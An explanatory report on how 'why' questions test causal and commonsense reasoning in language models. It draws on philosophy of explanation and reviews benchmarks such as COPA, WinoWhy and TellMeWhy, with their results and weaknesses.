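# Testing causal and commonsense reasoning in language models with "why" questions

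## What a "why" question asks that a factoid question does not

Question answering is a standard way to test computer systems that work with language. A tester asks the system a question in ordinary words and compares its reply with an answer known to be right. In recent years most of the systems tested have been large language models, which are trained on enormous quantities of text to predict the next word and, after further training, can hold a conversation and follow instructions. Researchers collect questions and answers into fixed sets, called benchmarks, so that they can test different models on the same material.

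Most benchmark questions are factoid questions, whose answer is one short fact that stands on its own, such as a name, a date or a place. A smaller body of work uses why questions, which take something as given and ask for its cause, its reason or its mechanism, meaning the intermediate steps by which a cause brings about its effect. *WikiWhy* (Ho, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference with two questions about the same rivers. "Where do the Tigris and Euphrates rivers meet?" asks for a place. "Why are precipitation levels falling in the Tigris and Euphrates river basin?" has the answer "climate change", which is just as short. But that answer asserts that one thing is causing another, and a reader can sensibly ask why again and expect to learn how a warming climate reduces rainfall there.

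The why questions in these benchmarks are about the world. Explainable AI, a separate field, deals with why a system gave the output it did, such as why a bank's model turned down a loan application. Tim Miller's survey of that field, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), is still useful here for its account of why questions in general.

### Three questions about Aristotle

"When did Aristotle die?" is a factoid question, and the answer is 322 BC. To get it right, a model must have stored the date and be able to retrieve it. Someone who knew only that Aristotle died in the fourth century BC and guessed a year at random would be right one time in a hundred. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Questions*, a question that begins with "who" or "which" may also have an indefinite number of possible answers, whereas a yes/no question has only a few, which are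 given in advance.

"Did Aristotle use a laptop?" is a yes/no question from StrategyQA, a benchmark of questions with unstated reasoning steps introduced in *Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?* (Geva, Khashabi and colleagues, 2021). To answer it by reasoning, a model has to realize that it should compare when Aristotle lived with when laptops appeared. But it only has to reply "yes" or "no". In the test set, 46.1% of the correct answers are "yes", so a program that always replies "no" scores 53.9%. A model can also reach "no" for a bad reason, for example because ancient philosophers and computers seldom appear together in its training text.

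"Why could Aristotle not have used a laptop?" gives away the answer to the yes/no question, so a model must explain that laptops appeared some 2,300 years after his death. There are no options to choose from, so guesses have no fixed success rate. A main reason *CommonWhy* (Toroghi, Moradi Kalarde and Sanner, 2026) gives for using why questions is that a model can reach a bare final answer through pattern matching or luck. The paper is clearly right about luck, but pattern matching is harder to exclude. The stock reply "it did not exist in his lifetime" fits almost any question that pairs an ancient person with a modern object, and a model could learn it without checking dates. How well a set of why questions resists this depends on how varied the questions are.

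Factoid tests mainly measure recall. SimpleQA, a widely used example that OpenAI released in 2024, consists of short questions that each have one indisputable answer, which the model must give from memory. A high score is evidence that a model has stored many facts and can retrieve them, but not that it can work out what follows from them. Some benchmarks add difficulty by chaining several look-ups together, but Ho and colleagues argue that this is mostly repeated retrieval and requires little understanding of how the things in question affect one another.

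### Causes, reasons and grounds

People use "because" for several kinds of answer. In 2006, the linguist Suzan Verberne and colleagues divided answers to why questions into four types, and Kalbaliyev and Sirts still use this scheme in their 2022 review, *Narrative Why-Question Answering*. A cause is an event that leads mechanically to another without anyone intending it. A motivation is a goal that leads an agent to act. A circumstance is an event that is a condition for another, and a generic purpose is the function of an object. The types overlap, and Verberne and colleagues found why questions that fit none of them.

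Three kinds of answer to a "why" question matter most for the tests in this report. A cause is an event or condition that brings about another, as when a pipe bursts because the water in it froze. A person's reason is their aim or motive for acting. One of the short stories in *TellMeWhy*, a benchmark by Lal, Mooney and colleagues (2021), opens with a man called Cam ordering a pizza, and the accepted answer to why he did so is that he was hungry. A ground, as this report uses the word, is a fact that makes something impossible without setting any event in motion. Toroghi and colleagues ask why the North Korean gymnast An Chang-ok could not have voted for Choi Kyu-hah, who became president of South Korea in 1979. The answer is that An is not a South Korean citizen. Toroghi and colleagues call such facts causes, which is common usage in the field, but a model that names the right ground has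 shown something different from a model that can explain why a pipe burst.

Philosophers disagree about what a complete answer must include. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bradford Skow (2016) holds that every answer to a why question identifies a cause or a ground. On this view, striking the match is a reason why it lit, while the laws of physics explain why striking it was a reason. Insa Lawler (2019) replies that the laws belong in the answer too. A benchmark designer who accepts "climate change" as a full answer about the rainfall follows Skow, while one who also requires the steps in between is closer to Lawler.

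### What a why question takes for granted

The philosopher Sylvain Bromberger gave the first influential account of why questions in 1966. As Miller explains in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Bromberger treats a why question as a yes/no question with "why" in front of it, and holds that it presupposes a settled answer to the yes/no question. "Why did they do that?" presupposes that they did it. If the presupposition is false, as in "Why did Aristotle use a laptop?", the question has no correct answer, and the proper response is to correct the presupposition.

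Bromberger then proposed that the correct answer names the exception to a general rule. His example concerns gases. Start with the rule that no sample of gas expands:

∀x (Gx → ¬Ex)

where G stands for being a sample of gas and E for expanding. The rule is false, and one repairs it with a list of exceptions, producing what Bromberger called an abnormic law:

∀x (Gx → (Ex ↔ (Tx ∨ Px ∨ Ax ∨ Dx)))

The letters T, P, A and D each stand for a condition under which gases expand. P, for example, is the condition that the pressure stays constant while the temperature rises. If a sample expanded under condition P, then the abnormic law, the fact that the sample is a gas, and the fact that P held together entail that it expanded. If we remove P and replace the abnormic law with the false rule, the premises entail that the sample did not expand. P is the answer because it makes the difference between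 the two predictions. The fact that the sample is a gas appears in both arguments, so it does not explain the expansion.

Bromberger wanted his account of "why" questions to exclude answers that imply a fact without explaining it. Imagine a 40-foot pole with a taut 50-foot wire running from its top to a point on the ground 30 feet from its base. The wire's length and position imply that the pole is 40 feet high, but they don't explain why it is. Bromberger's conditions exclude this answer. However, Paul Teller (1974) showed that they allow a reworded version, that the pole is 40 feet high because a 50-foot wire stretched from its top would touch the ground 30 feet from its base. No one has found a purely formal test that accepts all the good answers and no others.

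In *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, Bas van Fraassen (1980) makes the answer to a why question depend on context. He identifies the question with three things, written ⟨P, X, R⟩. P is the topic, the fact that needs explaining. X is the contrast class, a set of alternatives that includes P. R is a relevance relation, which fixes the kind of reason the questioner wants. A direct answer asserts that P is true, that every other member of X is false, and that some further proposition A, relevant in the sense of R, is true. The question presupposes that P is the only true member of X and that at least one relevant A exists.

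Changing the alternatives in X changes the question even when the words stay the same. If "Why did Adam eat the apple?" contrasts the apple with a pear, the answer is that Eve offered him an apple. If it contrasts eating the fruit with refusing it, the answer has to give a motive. Changing R also changes the question. Blood circulates through the body because the heart pumps it, and also in order to carry oxygen to the tissues, and which answer is apt depends on whether the questioner wants the process or the function. Some contrasts leave a question with no answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case in which untreated syphilis leads to paresis, a form of paralysis, in some patients purely by chance. If John is the only one of ten such patients to develop it, there may be no answer to why he did and the other nine did not. If the contrast is instead with Bill, who never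 had syphilis, the answer is that John had the disease.

Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected in 1987 that van Fraassen puts no limits on the relevance relation R, so almost anything could count as an answer to almost any why question. This is a serious objection in philosophy of science, and benchmark designers also face the problem. They must decide which kinds of reason to accept, and they usually do so without stating their choice.

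People rarely state the alternative they have in mind when they ask a "why" question. When asked why he robbed banks, Willie Sutton famously replied that banks are where the money is. He explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the questioner had wondered why he robbed at all. Besch and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, tested how people fill in the missing alternative, using fifteen short scenarios and 200 American participants. In one scenario, Sally opened a window and someone asked why. One group chose the alternative that the person asking had in mind, such as turning on the air conditioning. Other groups judged the same alternatives in different ways. The best predictor of the choices was what people thought could have happened instead once they knew the outcome (a correlation of 0.82). What people had expected beforehand (0.58) and similarity to the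 actual event (0.62) predicted the choices less well.

Besch and Gerstenberg then gave the task to four language models. Llama-3.1-70B picked the alternative most people picked in 12 of the 15 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in 10, and two much smaller models in 6 and 5. With three options per scenario, random guessing would match people's choice in about five. The larger models had some grasp of what a questioner means, but not a reliable one. There were few scenarios, and the models had to reply with a single letter, which left them no room to reason first.

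A why question can have several correct answers, which makes it harder to mark than a factoid question such as one asking for a date of death. In an example from Kalbaliyev and Sirts, a man opens a box to take out a slice of pizza. A correct answer to why he opened it could be that the pizza was in it, that the box was closed, that he was hungry, that he wanted to eat pizza, or that he wanted a slice. The first two answers give causes and the others give his reasons, and the question doesn't indicate which kind the questioner wants.

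### Commonsense knowledge and reasoning backwards

None of the five answers would make sense to someone who did not know that people eat when they are hungry and that you have to open a closed box to get what is inside. This is commonsense knowledge, the general knowledge of how people and the everyday world work that writers usually leave out because their readers already have it. The Aristotle questions also depend on commonsense knowledge, in their case that nobody can use a thing that does not exist yet.

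The yes/no question and the why question draw on the same knowledge in different directions. Answering "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" is a matter of deduction, reasoning from premises to what follows from them. Aristotle died in 322 BC, laptops date from the 1980s, nobody uses an object that appears after their death, and therefore he did not. Abduction runs the other way. It starts from something taken as given and looks for a cause or reason that would explain it. Toroghi and colleagues build their benchmark around this idea. Stripped of its details, their condition for a correct answer is

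A ∧ K ⇒ E

where E is the fact in the question, K is the background knowledge about the people and things it mentions, and A is the candidate answer. If A and K together guarantee E, then A is a possible explanation. More than one A may qualify. For An Chang-ok the benchmark lists three: An is not a South Korean citizen, An's birth in 2003 came long after Choi took office, and Choi did not come to power through a public election.

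On its own, the condition is too weak. The wire and the pole satisfy it, and so do some false answers. An was not born in 2010, but a birth in that year would also have ruled out a vote in 1979. A good answer must be true and explain the fact in question, and checking that it explains takes human judgement or something that stands in for it.

The two directions are also more similar in practice than their labels suggest. A model that properly works out that Aristotle never used a laptop has already found the fact that explains why he didn't. Asking why has the advantage of making the model state that fact, so a tester can check whether it is the right one.

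Tests also differ in what they give the model. Some supply a story or an article, so the task is partly reading comprehension. In closed-book tests, the model has only the question and what it learned in training, so each question must make sense on its own. Ho and colleagues, who drew their questions from Wikipedia, had workers add the necessary context, because nobody can say why "the river" changed course without knowing which river. Even in a closed-book test, the model may have seen the source article in training and be able to draw on it, a problem known as contamination.

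### Seeing, doing and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl also distinguishes three levels of questions in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018). His work on causal inference shapes much of the debate about whether machines can reason about causes. A barometer, which measures air pressure, can illustrate all three levels.

- Association concerns what tends to go with what. The needle has dropped; is rain likely?
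- Intervention concerns the result of acting. If I push the needle down with my finger, will it rain?
- A counterfactual question concerns what would have happened had something been different. It rained yesterday after the air pressure fell; would it have stayed dry if the pressure had held?

Pearl puts "why?" at the third level because saying that the fall in pressure was why it rained implies something about what would have happened if the pressure had not fallen. He also holds that answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one. Years of barometer readings show that low needles and rain go together, but the readings would look the same if the needle somehow caused the rain. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, by Elias Bareinboim and colleagues, proves that data from one level are almost never enough to answer questions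 at a higher one.

A language model that learns from patterns in text could answer a why question correctly by more than accident, because text is full of statements that people made after experimenting and after thinking about what might have been. A model trained on it therefore has second-hand information from all three levels. For the same reason, a correct answer to a why question is weak evidence that the model did any counterfactual reasoning itself, since it may only be repeating someone else's conclusion.

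### How seldom older benchmarks asked why

Well-known question collections contain few causal questions. *CausalQA* (Bondarenko, Wolska and colleagues, 2022) searched ten large collections for questions about causes and effects, including those without the word "why", such as "What causes broken blood vessels?", and compiled them into a corpus called Webis-CausalQA-22. The table shows some of its counts and a separate count by Lal and colleagues for NarrativeQA, a set of questions about books and films.

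| Collection | Where the questions came from | All questions | Causal questions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Paid workers, from Wikipedia | 112,662 | 390 | 0.4% |
| TriviaQA | Quiz websites | 109,767 | 703 | 0.6% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | Paid workers, from Wikipedia | 142,192 | 3,209 | 2.3% |
| ELI5 | A Reddit forum for simple explanations | 272,634 | 131,033 | 48.0% |
| NarrativeQA | Annotators, from plot summaries | 46,765 | 4,573 (why questions only) | 9.8% |

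The Webis figures are somewhat low because Bondarenko and colleagues found the questions with seven word patterns, which caught about 80% of the causal questions in a hand-labelled sample. Correcting for this would still leave HotpotQA's share of causal questions below 0.5%. The correction is rough, since the sample had only 86 causal questions and the two people who labelled it agreed only moderately on what counts as causal. Only about half of the questions in the whole Webis corpus matched the pattern for "why", so why questions are even rarer than causal questions. The NarrativeQA figure is also approximate. Kalbaliyev and Sirts counted 4,179 why questions after removing those that merely contain the word "why".

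People ask causal questions much more often than the quiz-style datasets suggest. Bondarenko and colleagues applied translated versions of their patterns to about 1.5 billion question-like searches made on the Russian search engine Yandex in 2012, and matched 81.7 million, or roughly 5%. About 50 million of these were why questions, many of them practical, such as why the user could not log in to a social network. Another 11 million asked what happens if something occurs, and about 90% of a sample of a thousand of these were about the meaning of dreams. Excluding the dream questions lowers the overall share only slightly. The evidence is limited to one search engine in one year, but the share is about ten times that in HotpotQA and TriviaQA.

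Lal and colleagues list the early collections made up only of why questions. Verberne and colleagues published two, in 2006 and 2007, each with fewer than 400 questions written by native speakers. NTCIR-6, part of a Japanese series of evaluation workshops, had 200 questions on Japanese news. Mrozinski and colleagues collected 695 questions on Wikipedia articles in 2008. Lal and colleagues judged all of these too small to improve a model's handling of why questions in stories, and in 2021 they found no large collection about why the characters in a story act as they do.

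## Choosing a cause from a list and writing one after a story

Testers can check whether a model understands causes by having it pick one from a list or write its own. Multiple choice is much easier to mark, since a program only has to check which option the model picked. It is also an easier task, because the right cause is already listed and the model only has to judge that it fits better than the others. People often recognize an explanation that they would not have thought of themselves.

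### Picking one of two causes

In 2011, Melissa Roemmele, Cosmin Adrian Bejan and Andrew Gordon published the Choice of Plausible Alternatives (COPA), the best-known multiple-choice test of everyday causes. It has 1,000 items, half for development and half for testing. Each item states a premise, asks for either its cause or its result, and gives two options. In one item, the premise is that a man broke his toe, and the possible causes are that he got a hole in his sock or that he dropped a hammer on his foot. The position of the right option is random, so guessing should score 50%, as Gordon notes in *Choice of Plausible Alternatives (COPA)*. According to *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026), both options should be at least slightly plausible, so that the model has to compare them.

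A system can get the toe item right by knowing that a falling hammer can break a bone, or just by noticing that "toe" and "foot" often appear near each other in text. The leading methods before neural networks used only this second kind of information, which Pearl calls association. They chose the option whose words went best with those of the premise, as measured by pointwise mutual information, which is how much more often two words occur together than chance would predict. One such program scored 65.4% in 2011, and a refined version reached 71.4% in 2017, about 21 points above guessing.

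### Cues in the wording

In 2019, two language models did better after fine-tuning (further training) on COPA's 500 development items. BERT scored 76.5%, and RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, scored 87.7%. Kavumba and colleagues (2019) reported these scores in *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever* and tested whether the models had reached them by reasoning or by relying on unintended cues. The title refers to a horse that appeared to do simple mental tasks but was reacting to cues its handler gave unintentionally.

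The main test was to remove the premise. A model given the options "He got a hole in his sock" and "He dropped a hammer on his foot", but not the sentence about what happened to the man, has no basis for choosing and should score about 50%. RoBERTa, trained and tested on the options alone, scored 59.6%.

The extra points came from small imbalances in wording. For each word, Kavumba and colleagues counted the items in which it appears in one option but not the other. If there are α such items out of n, and the word is in the correct option in c of them, then

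coverage = α / n  and  productivity = c / α

A word with a productivity of 50% doesn't help a model choose between options, but some words that have nothing to do with causes had higher or lower productivities. The word "a" appeared in only one option in 106 of the 500 development items, a coverage of 21.2%. That option was correct in about 61 of them, a productivity of 57.5%. "Was" had a productivity of 61.8%. "The" had a productivity of 38.8%, which is just as useful because a model can learn to avoid the option that contains it.

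Kavumba and colleagues then split the test set into 190 easy items, which the model without premises got right in all three of its training runs, and 310 hard ones. BERT scored 83.9% on the easy items and 71.9% on the hard ones. This gap probably overstates how much BERT relied on cues. The 2017 word-counting program, which had never trained on COPA, also did better on the easy items (75.3% against 69.0%), so some of them must be easier even without the cues.

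Kavumba and colleagues ran a cleaner test by changing the training data. For every development item, they wrote a second item with the same two options but a new premise that made the wrong option right. For the toe item, the new premise was that the man hid his feet, and the hole in his sock became the correct cause. In the resulting set, Balanced COPA, every option is right once and wrong once, so no word in the options can predict the answer. BERT trained on this set scored 74.7% on the easy test items and 74.4% on the hard ones. Its advantage on the easy items had almost disappeared, but its overall score of 74.5% was barely different from before. RoBERTa scored 89.0%, slightly more than before.

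BERT had used the cues when they were present but could manage without them. This doesn't show that it reasoned about causes, because balancing the options leaves the associations between premise and option in place, and Kavumba and colleagues say that association is enough to solve most of COPA. One of their side experiments supports this. BERT's original training included judging whether one sentence plausibly follows another, and the smaller version of BERT scored 66.4% using only that skill, with no COPA training.

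COPA is now too easy to tell strong models apart. A fine-tuned RoBERTa had already reached 90.6% by 2019, with only 355 million parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), which is tiny by current standards. COPA's items have also been public for 15 years. *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), which still uses COPA as one of its test sets, warns that models may have seen COPA's source articles, mostly from August and September 2008, in training. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* separates the two options in each item and treats each as a statement that is more or less likely given the premise. It keeps only the items about results, because earlier research had found that people's estimates of how likely a cause is are complicated, a difficulty that a forced choice between two causes hides.

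Benchmarks other than COPA also contain wording cues. *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans* (2024) found that single words and pairs of adjacent words in a question could predict the correct option on several of the current multiple-choice benchmarks it tested. A model could therefore score above chance on these benchmarks without the ability they are meant to test, but the result does not show that any particular model does so.

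### Asking for the reason as well

A model can pick the right answer for a bad reason, so a tester can ask it to pick the reason too. Hongming Zhang, Xinran Zhao and Yangqiu Song did this with Winograd schemas, which Hector Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern proposed in 2012 as a test of commonsense knowledge. A schema is a pair of short texts that differ by a word or so, which changes what a pronoun refers to. In "The fish ate the worm. It was hungry", "it" is the fish. If "tasty" replaces "hungry", "it" is the worm. Grammar doesn't show which one "it" refers to, and the designers tried to rule out help from word statistics, so the reader has to know that hungry things eat and tasty things get eaten.

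By 2020, language models could solve most of these schemas. *WinoWhy* (Zhang, Zhao and Song, 2020) tests whether the models also know why the answers are right. It includes three kinds of candidate reason for each of 273 schemas. People wrote the first kind to explain their own answers, for example that hungry things tend to eat. The second kind are reasons people gave for the other schema in the pair, which are on the right topic but support the wrong answer. GPT-2, an early text generator, produced the third kind by completing sentences such as "It refers to fish because". Five people judged each candidate. Dropping the unclear cases left 1,270 good reasons and 1,595 bad ones, so a program that rejects every reason scores 55.67%.

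The best model was the larger RoBERTa after training on WinoGrande, a set of 43,972 similar pronoun problems. The training raised its score on the schemas from 52.75% to 87.55%, but its score on the reasons rose by only 2.5 points, to 58.18%. The training therefore did little to help RoBERTa tell a good reason from a bad one.

However, the method may have made the models look worse than they were. Zhang and colleagues joined each reason to its schema to make a single sentence and used the probability the model assigned to that sentence as the reason's score. That probability depends on wording, among other things, as well as on whether the reason is good, so a fluent bad reason may score higher than a clumsily worded good one, especially when a language model wrote the bad one. Some reasons also work for both halves of a pair. "Only small objects can fit into large objects" explains both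 why a trophy that is too large won't fit into a suitcase and why a suitcase that is too small won't hold the trophy.

When Zhang and colleagues trained models on the reasons themselves, the best reached 77.77%. They suspected the gain came from fitting the data set rather than from better reasoning. GPT-2's reasons were often recognizably odd (one ended in stray initials), so a model could learn to reject many bad reasons by their style.

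These reasons also differ in kind from the causes in COPA. A dropped hammer causes a broken toe, whereas "hungry things tend to eat" justifies reading "it" as the fish. The people who sorted the reasons by type of knowledge found this distinction hard. Zhang and colleagues had to remove "causal" from the list of types because people wanted to apply it to everything, arguing that any reason in some sense causes a decision.

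Two other collections of explanations for Winograd problems followed. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) reviewed all three and concluded that systems could by then solve the schemas but still did not seem able to identify the correct explanations. The finding about explanations applies to models from before ChatGPT and may not hold for the much stronger models of 2026.

### One score for questions of unequal difficulty

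A multiple-choice score is also an average, so it can hide large differences between questions. *Beyond Surface Simplicity* (Lian, Sun and colleagues, 2025) examines four multiple-choice benchmarks, including CommonsenseQA, a widely used set of questions about everyday knowledge. It gives the CommonsenseQA example "Where do all animals live?", with the options the moon, fairgrounds, the surface of the earth, a meadow and zoos. The model has to work out that "all" rules out zoos and meadows, where some animals do live, so the question requires more than the simple recall it appears to test.

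To measure how much reasoning a question needs, Lian and colleagues had a model, Llama 3.1 8B, write several chains of reasoning for it. They kept those that reached the correct answer, had a language model break each one down into separate pieces of knowledge, and selected the chain S* with the fewest pieces. The difficulty d of a question Q is the number of pieces in that chain that the question does not already supply:

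d(Q) = |K(S*) \ K(Q)|

where K stands for the set of pieces of knowledge in a text. They then sorted each benchmark's questions by d and compared the easiest third with the hardest.

On CommonsenseQA, Llama 3.1 8B answered 84.1% of the easiest third correctly and 59.3% of the hardest, a gap of 24.8 points and the largest in the study. This result is partly circular, because Llama also produced the difficulty ratings, and a model may reason longer about questions that confuse it. Gemma 2 9B's results are better evidence because it had no part in the ratings. Its gap was 19.6 points on CommonsenseQA and ranged from 7.1 to 13.6 on the other three benchmarks. Both models are small and had to answer without writing out their reasoning first, which probably hurt them most on the questions that needed it. Training on CommonsenseQA cut Llama's gap to 12.7 points, mostly by raising its score on the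 hard questions.

The overall score doesn't show whether a model lacks the knowledge or has it but cannot combine it, so two models with the same score can have different weaknesses.

### Choosing and writing compared directly

One task exists in both forms, so researchers can test whether skill at choosing an explanation carries over to writing one. In 2019 Chandra Bhagavatula and colleagues built a test of abduction from pairs of observations, one from the start of a story and one from its end. If a woman leaves home with an umbrella and comes back soaked, for example, a good explanation would be that the wind broke the umbrella. The model picks one of two explanations in the multiple-choice version and writes its own in the other.

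In *NovaCOMET*, West, Le Bras and colleagues (2023) gave both versions to several models. Two of them, T0 and Flan-T5, are the same kind of model, trained on many tasks at once. They scored almost the same at choosing the explanation, 70.3% and 70.7%, but very differently at writing one. On a scale from 0 to 1, human raters gave T0's answers an average of 0.25 and Flan-T5's an average of 0.66. They rated only 100 answers per model, though the difference is far too large to be due to sampling.

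### TellMeWhy

In TellMeWhy, the model writes its own answer instead of choosing from options. Lal and colleagues built the dataset on ROCStories, a collection of 45,496 everyday five-sentence stories. A program parsed each sentence and turned its action into a question, so that "Cam ordered a pizza" became "Why did Cam order a pizza?" This produced over 113,000 questions, and the researchers drew a random sample from the stories that had at least three.

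Three crowd workers answered each question in their own words. They saw the story and the start of an answer, such as "Cam ordered a pizza because", and were told not to copy phrases from the story. They also marked whether the story contained the answer and which sentence, if any, had helped them. After discarding questions that any worker found incomprehensible, Lal and colleagues had three reference answers for each of 30,519 why questions about 9,636 stories. They kept 464 of these questions as a hidden test set for the final evaluation.

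In Cam's story, he takes the pizza home and opens the box to take out a slice, but finds that the shop has not cut it. He can't find his pizza cutter, so he has to use his chef's knife. The question is why he ordered the pizza, and one reference answer is that he was hungry. Hunger isn't mentioned in the story, whereas the reasons he used a knife are all there. To answer, the reader has to know why people order pizza, and then check that the reason suits someone who goes straight for a slice when he gets home. Hunger is the natural answer, though Cam might have ordered out of habit.

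Lal and colleagues call this an implicit-answer question, which means that at least two of the three workers could not find the answer in the story. Such questions make up 28.82% of the total and 55.03% of those about the first action in a story, when nothing has happened yet that could explain it. For other story collections, Kalbaliyev and Sirts list published estimates ranging from 25.5% of questions in FairytaleQA, which is based on fairy tales, to 93.8% in CosmosQA, a multiple-choice set based on blog posts.

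The line between stated and unstated answers is less sharp than these percentages suggest. In another TellMeWhy story, Sandra, who works at a zoo, goes to look at the polar bears on her lunch break, watches them eat fish, and takes pictures to share with friends. The accepted answer to why she went is that she wanted to take pictures, and Lal and colleagues present this as coming directly from the text. But we are told only that she took pictures, not that she went in order to take them. Kalbaliyev and Sirts distinguish causes that a text marks with a word such as "because" from unmarked ones, where the reader has to infer the link. Sandra's reason is unmarked, so a model can get it right either by understanding why she went or by finding a suitable action in a later sentence.

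People's answers to these questions varied. The three answers to a question shared on average only 26.12% of their words, and all three were nearly identical in only 150 cases. Lal and colleagues had new raters judge the answers in the hidden test set, and the raters found 95.47% of them valid, meaning that the answer gave a plausible reason that fit the story.

### What the models of 2021 wrote

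Lal and colleagues fine-tuned several models on the training questions and had people rate the answers of the best two. These were T5, a general text model from Google, and UnifiedQA, a version of T5 specialized for question answering that performs well on 20 data sets. Automatic scoring agreed too poorly with the raters to replace them. The models' answers were mostly grammatical but were valid far less often than human answers, and the models did even worse when the story did not contain the answer.

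The follow-up paper *Using Commonsense Knowledge to Answer Why-Questions* (Lal, Tandon and colleagues, 2022) gives average ratings for the best 2021 result. Raters had scored each answer from −2 (strongly disagree that it is valid) to 2 (strongly agree). The model's answers averaged 0.36 across all questions and −0.27 on questions whose answers the story doesn't state, so raters leaned towards rejecting those answers. People's answers averaged 1.35 and 1.28 respectively.

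The models answered mainly by copying from the story. Lal and colleagues counted an answer as copied if more than 90% of its words appeared there.

| Who wrote the answers | Copied answers | Average share of words found in the story |
|---|---|---|
| T5 before fine-tuning | 5.50% | 53.71% |
| T5 after fine-tuning | 59.44% | 85.91% |
| UnifiedQA | 27.44% | 76.51% |
| People | 35.03% | 57.04% |

People's answers count as copied surprisingly often, given that their instructions forbade copying. The answers are only about seven or eight words long, and many of those words are names, pronouns and other common words that any answer about the story would contain, so the measure counts some answers that people wrote themselves as copied. But T5's rate is far higher than people's, and fine-tuning caused the copying, since T5 hardly copied beforehand. Most of the training questions can be answered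 with words from the story, and T5 had apparently learned to look for answers there, but the story about Cam's pizza doesn't contain a suitable one.

### Larger models and added knowledge

T5's poor rating was partly due to how its input was formatted. When Lal, Tandon and colleagues changed the marker that separates the question from the story, T5's average rating rose from 0.36 to 0.58. They then tested much larger models and gave each model extra commonsense knowledge.

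The knowledge came from COMET, a model that generates likely causes, effects and motives for an event. One TellMeWhy question is why Kelsi was excited to try out bright red hair. COMET's suggestions for that sentence included "to be fashionable" and less helpful ones such as "get a wig". Lal, Tandon and colleagues turned the suggestions into full sentences and added them to the input, up to five for the smallest model and one for the largest. The T5 models were fine-tuned on TellMeWhy, while GPT-3, OpenAI's large model at the time, answered without training on the task. The table shows the share of answers to the hidden test questions that raters judged valid.

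| Model | All questions | Questions with unstated answers |
|---|---|---|
| T5, 220 million parameters | 61% | 42% |
| The same with added knowledge | 73% | 61% |
| T5, 11 billion parameters | 84% | 75% |
| The same with added knowledge | 85% | 77% |
| GPT-3, about 175 billion parameters | 83% | 80% |
| The same with added knowledge | 87% | 85% |
| People | 99% | 97% |

Model size made more difference than added knowledge. Going from the small T5 to the large one raised the score on unstated answers by 33 points and cut the gap between that score and the score on all questions from 19 points to nine. GPT-3's gap was only three points. This makes sense if unstated answers depend on commonsense knowledge, because larger models trained on more text have more of it. COMET's suggestions raised the small T5's score on these questions by 19 points, but the large T5's by only two. The gains from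 added knowledge are probably a little inflated, because Lal, Tandon and colleagues chose their settings by comparing ratings on the same hidden questions they used for the final scores.

The average scores don't show how GPT-3's mistakes differed from people's. Raters gave the top score to 52% of the answers from GPT-3 with added knowledge, against 44% of people's answers. But about one in ten of GPT-3's answers scored zero or less, while people's answers almost never did. In one story, Maggie leaves a cup of green juice standing and returns to find that the juice has separated and tastes odd. GPT-3 explained that she left the cup because it was too heavy. That could explain leaving some objects behind, but not a cup she had just been drinking from.

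GPT-3 also benefited from the ambiguity of "why". Another story begins with the news that Matt and Sarah were pregnant, and the question is why. One person answered that they had been intimate, which is the cause. GPT-3 answered that they wanted to have a baby, which is a reason. Both answers are acceptable, but the raters preferred GPT-3's, giving it 2 and the person's 1. A high rating can thus depend partly on guessing which kind of answer the raters have in mind.

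In 2023, West and colleagues tested more models on 100 TellMeWhy questions. Raters judged how often each answer would be true, on a scale from 0 to 1. LLaMA-7B, a model trained only to continue text, averaged 0.46. Alpaca-7B, the same model after training to follow instructions, averaged 0.85. That training mostly taught the model how to respond to requests, so LLaMA probably scored low more because it misinterpreted the task than because it lacked knowledge of why people do things. The highest average was 0.93, for NovaCOMET, an 11-billion-parameter model that West and colleagues had trained on about two million commonsense inferences written by OpenAI's models. The scale differs from the one Lal, Tandon and colleagues used, so 0.93 does not mean that 93% of the answers were valid. West and colleagues also did not have answers written by people rated for comparison.

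All of these models are now several generations old. GPT-3 scored 87% in 2022 without any training on the task, so current models can probably do at least that well with short everyday stories.

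## Knowing that a cause has an effect and knowing how it does

In TellMeWhy, "he was hungry" is a complete answer to why someone ordered pizza, and hardly anyone would ask how hunger leads to that. But people often want to know how causes in science and history produce their effects. A model that gives "climate change" as the reason precipitation is falling in the Tigris and Euphrates basin may have memorized that link without being able to explain it. Ho and colleagues designed WikiWhy to expose this gap by giving the model a cause and an effect and asking why the first leads to the second.

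### What a mechanism adds to a causal link

In the nineteenth century, about 10% of women who gave birth in the First Clinic of the Vienna General Hospital died of puerperal fever, against less than 4% in the Second Clinic. Expectant mothers begged for a place in the Second Clinic because they believed the First was dangerous, but nobody could explain why more women died there. The physician Ignaz Semmelweis discovered that doctors in the First Clinic went from autopsies to deliveries with matter from the corpses on their hands, while the midwives in the Second Clinic did no autopsies. After he made staff wash their hands, cases fell.

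Vasil and Lombrozo (2022) argue in *Explanations and Causal Judgments Are Differentially Sensitive to Covariation and Mechanism Information* that people can accept "C causes E" and still find "E happened because of C" unsatisfying because they don't know the mechanism. Five experiments with 1,730 participants support the distinction. Participants read about invented relationships, for example that coastal residents who raise twins detect approaching tsunamis early. The researchers varied how strongly the two things went together and whether participants learned of a mechanism. How strongly they went together had more effect on judgements of how strongly one caused the other, while a full mechanism had more effect on judgements of how good the explanation was.

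Knowing the mechanism also helps with new cases. Someone who knows about the doctors' hands can say whether a doctor in sterile gloves would be safe in the First Clinic and whether moving the same doctors to another building would help, while someone who knows only that the clinic is dangerous cannot.

People often think they know how a cause produces its effect when they know only that it does. Gaviria and Corredor (2024), in *Understanding, fast and shallow*, describe experiments by the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil, who asked people to rate how well they understood devices such as zips and can openers. After writing step-by-step explanations of a few of the devices, the participants rated their understanding lower. They had overrated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of plain facts such as capital cities. If people can misjudge themselves this way,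 a tester should not assume that a model that confidently states a causal link can also explain the steps.

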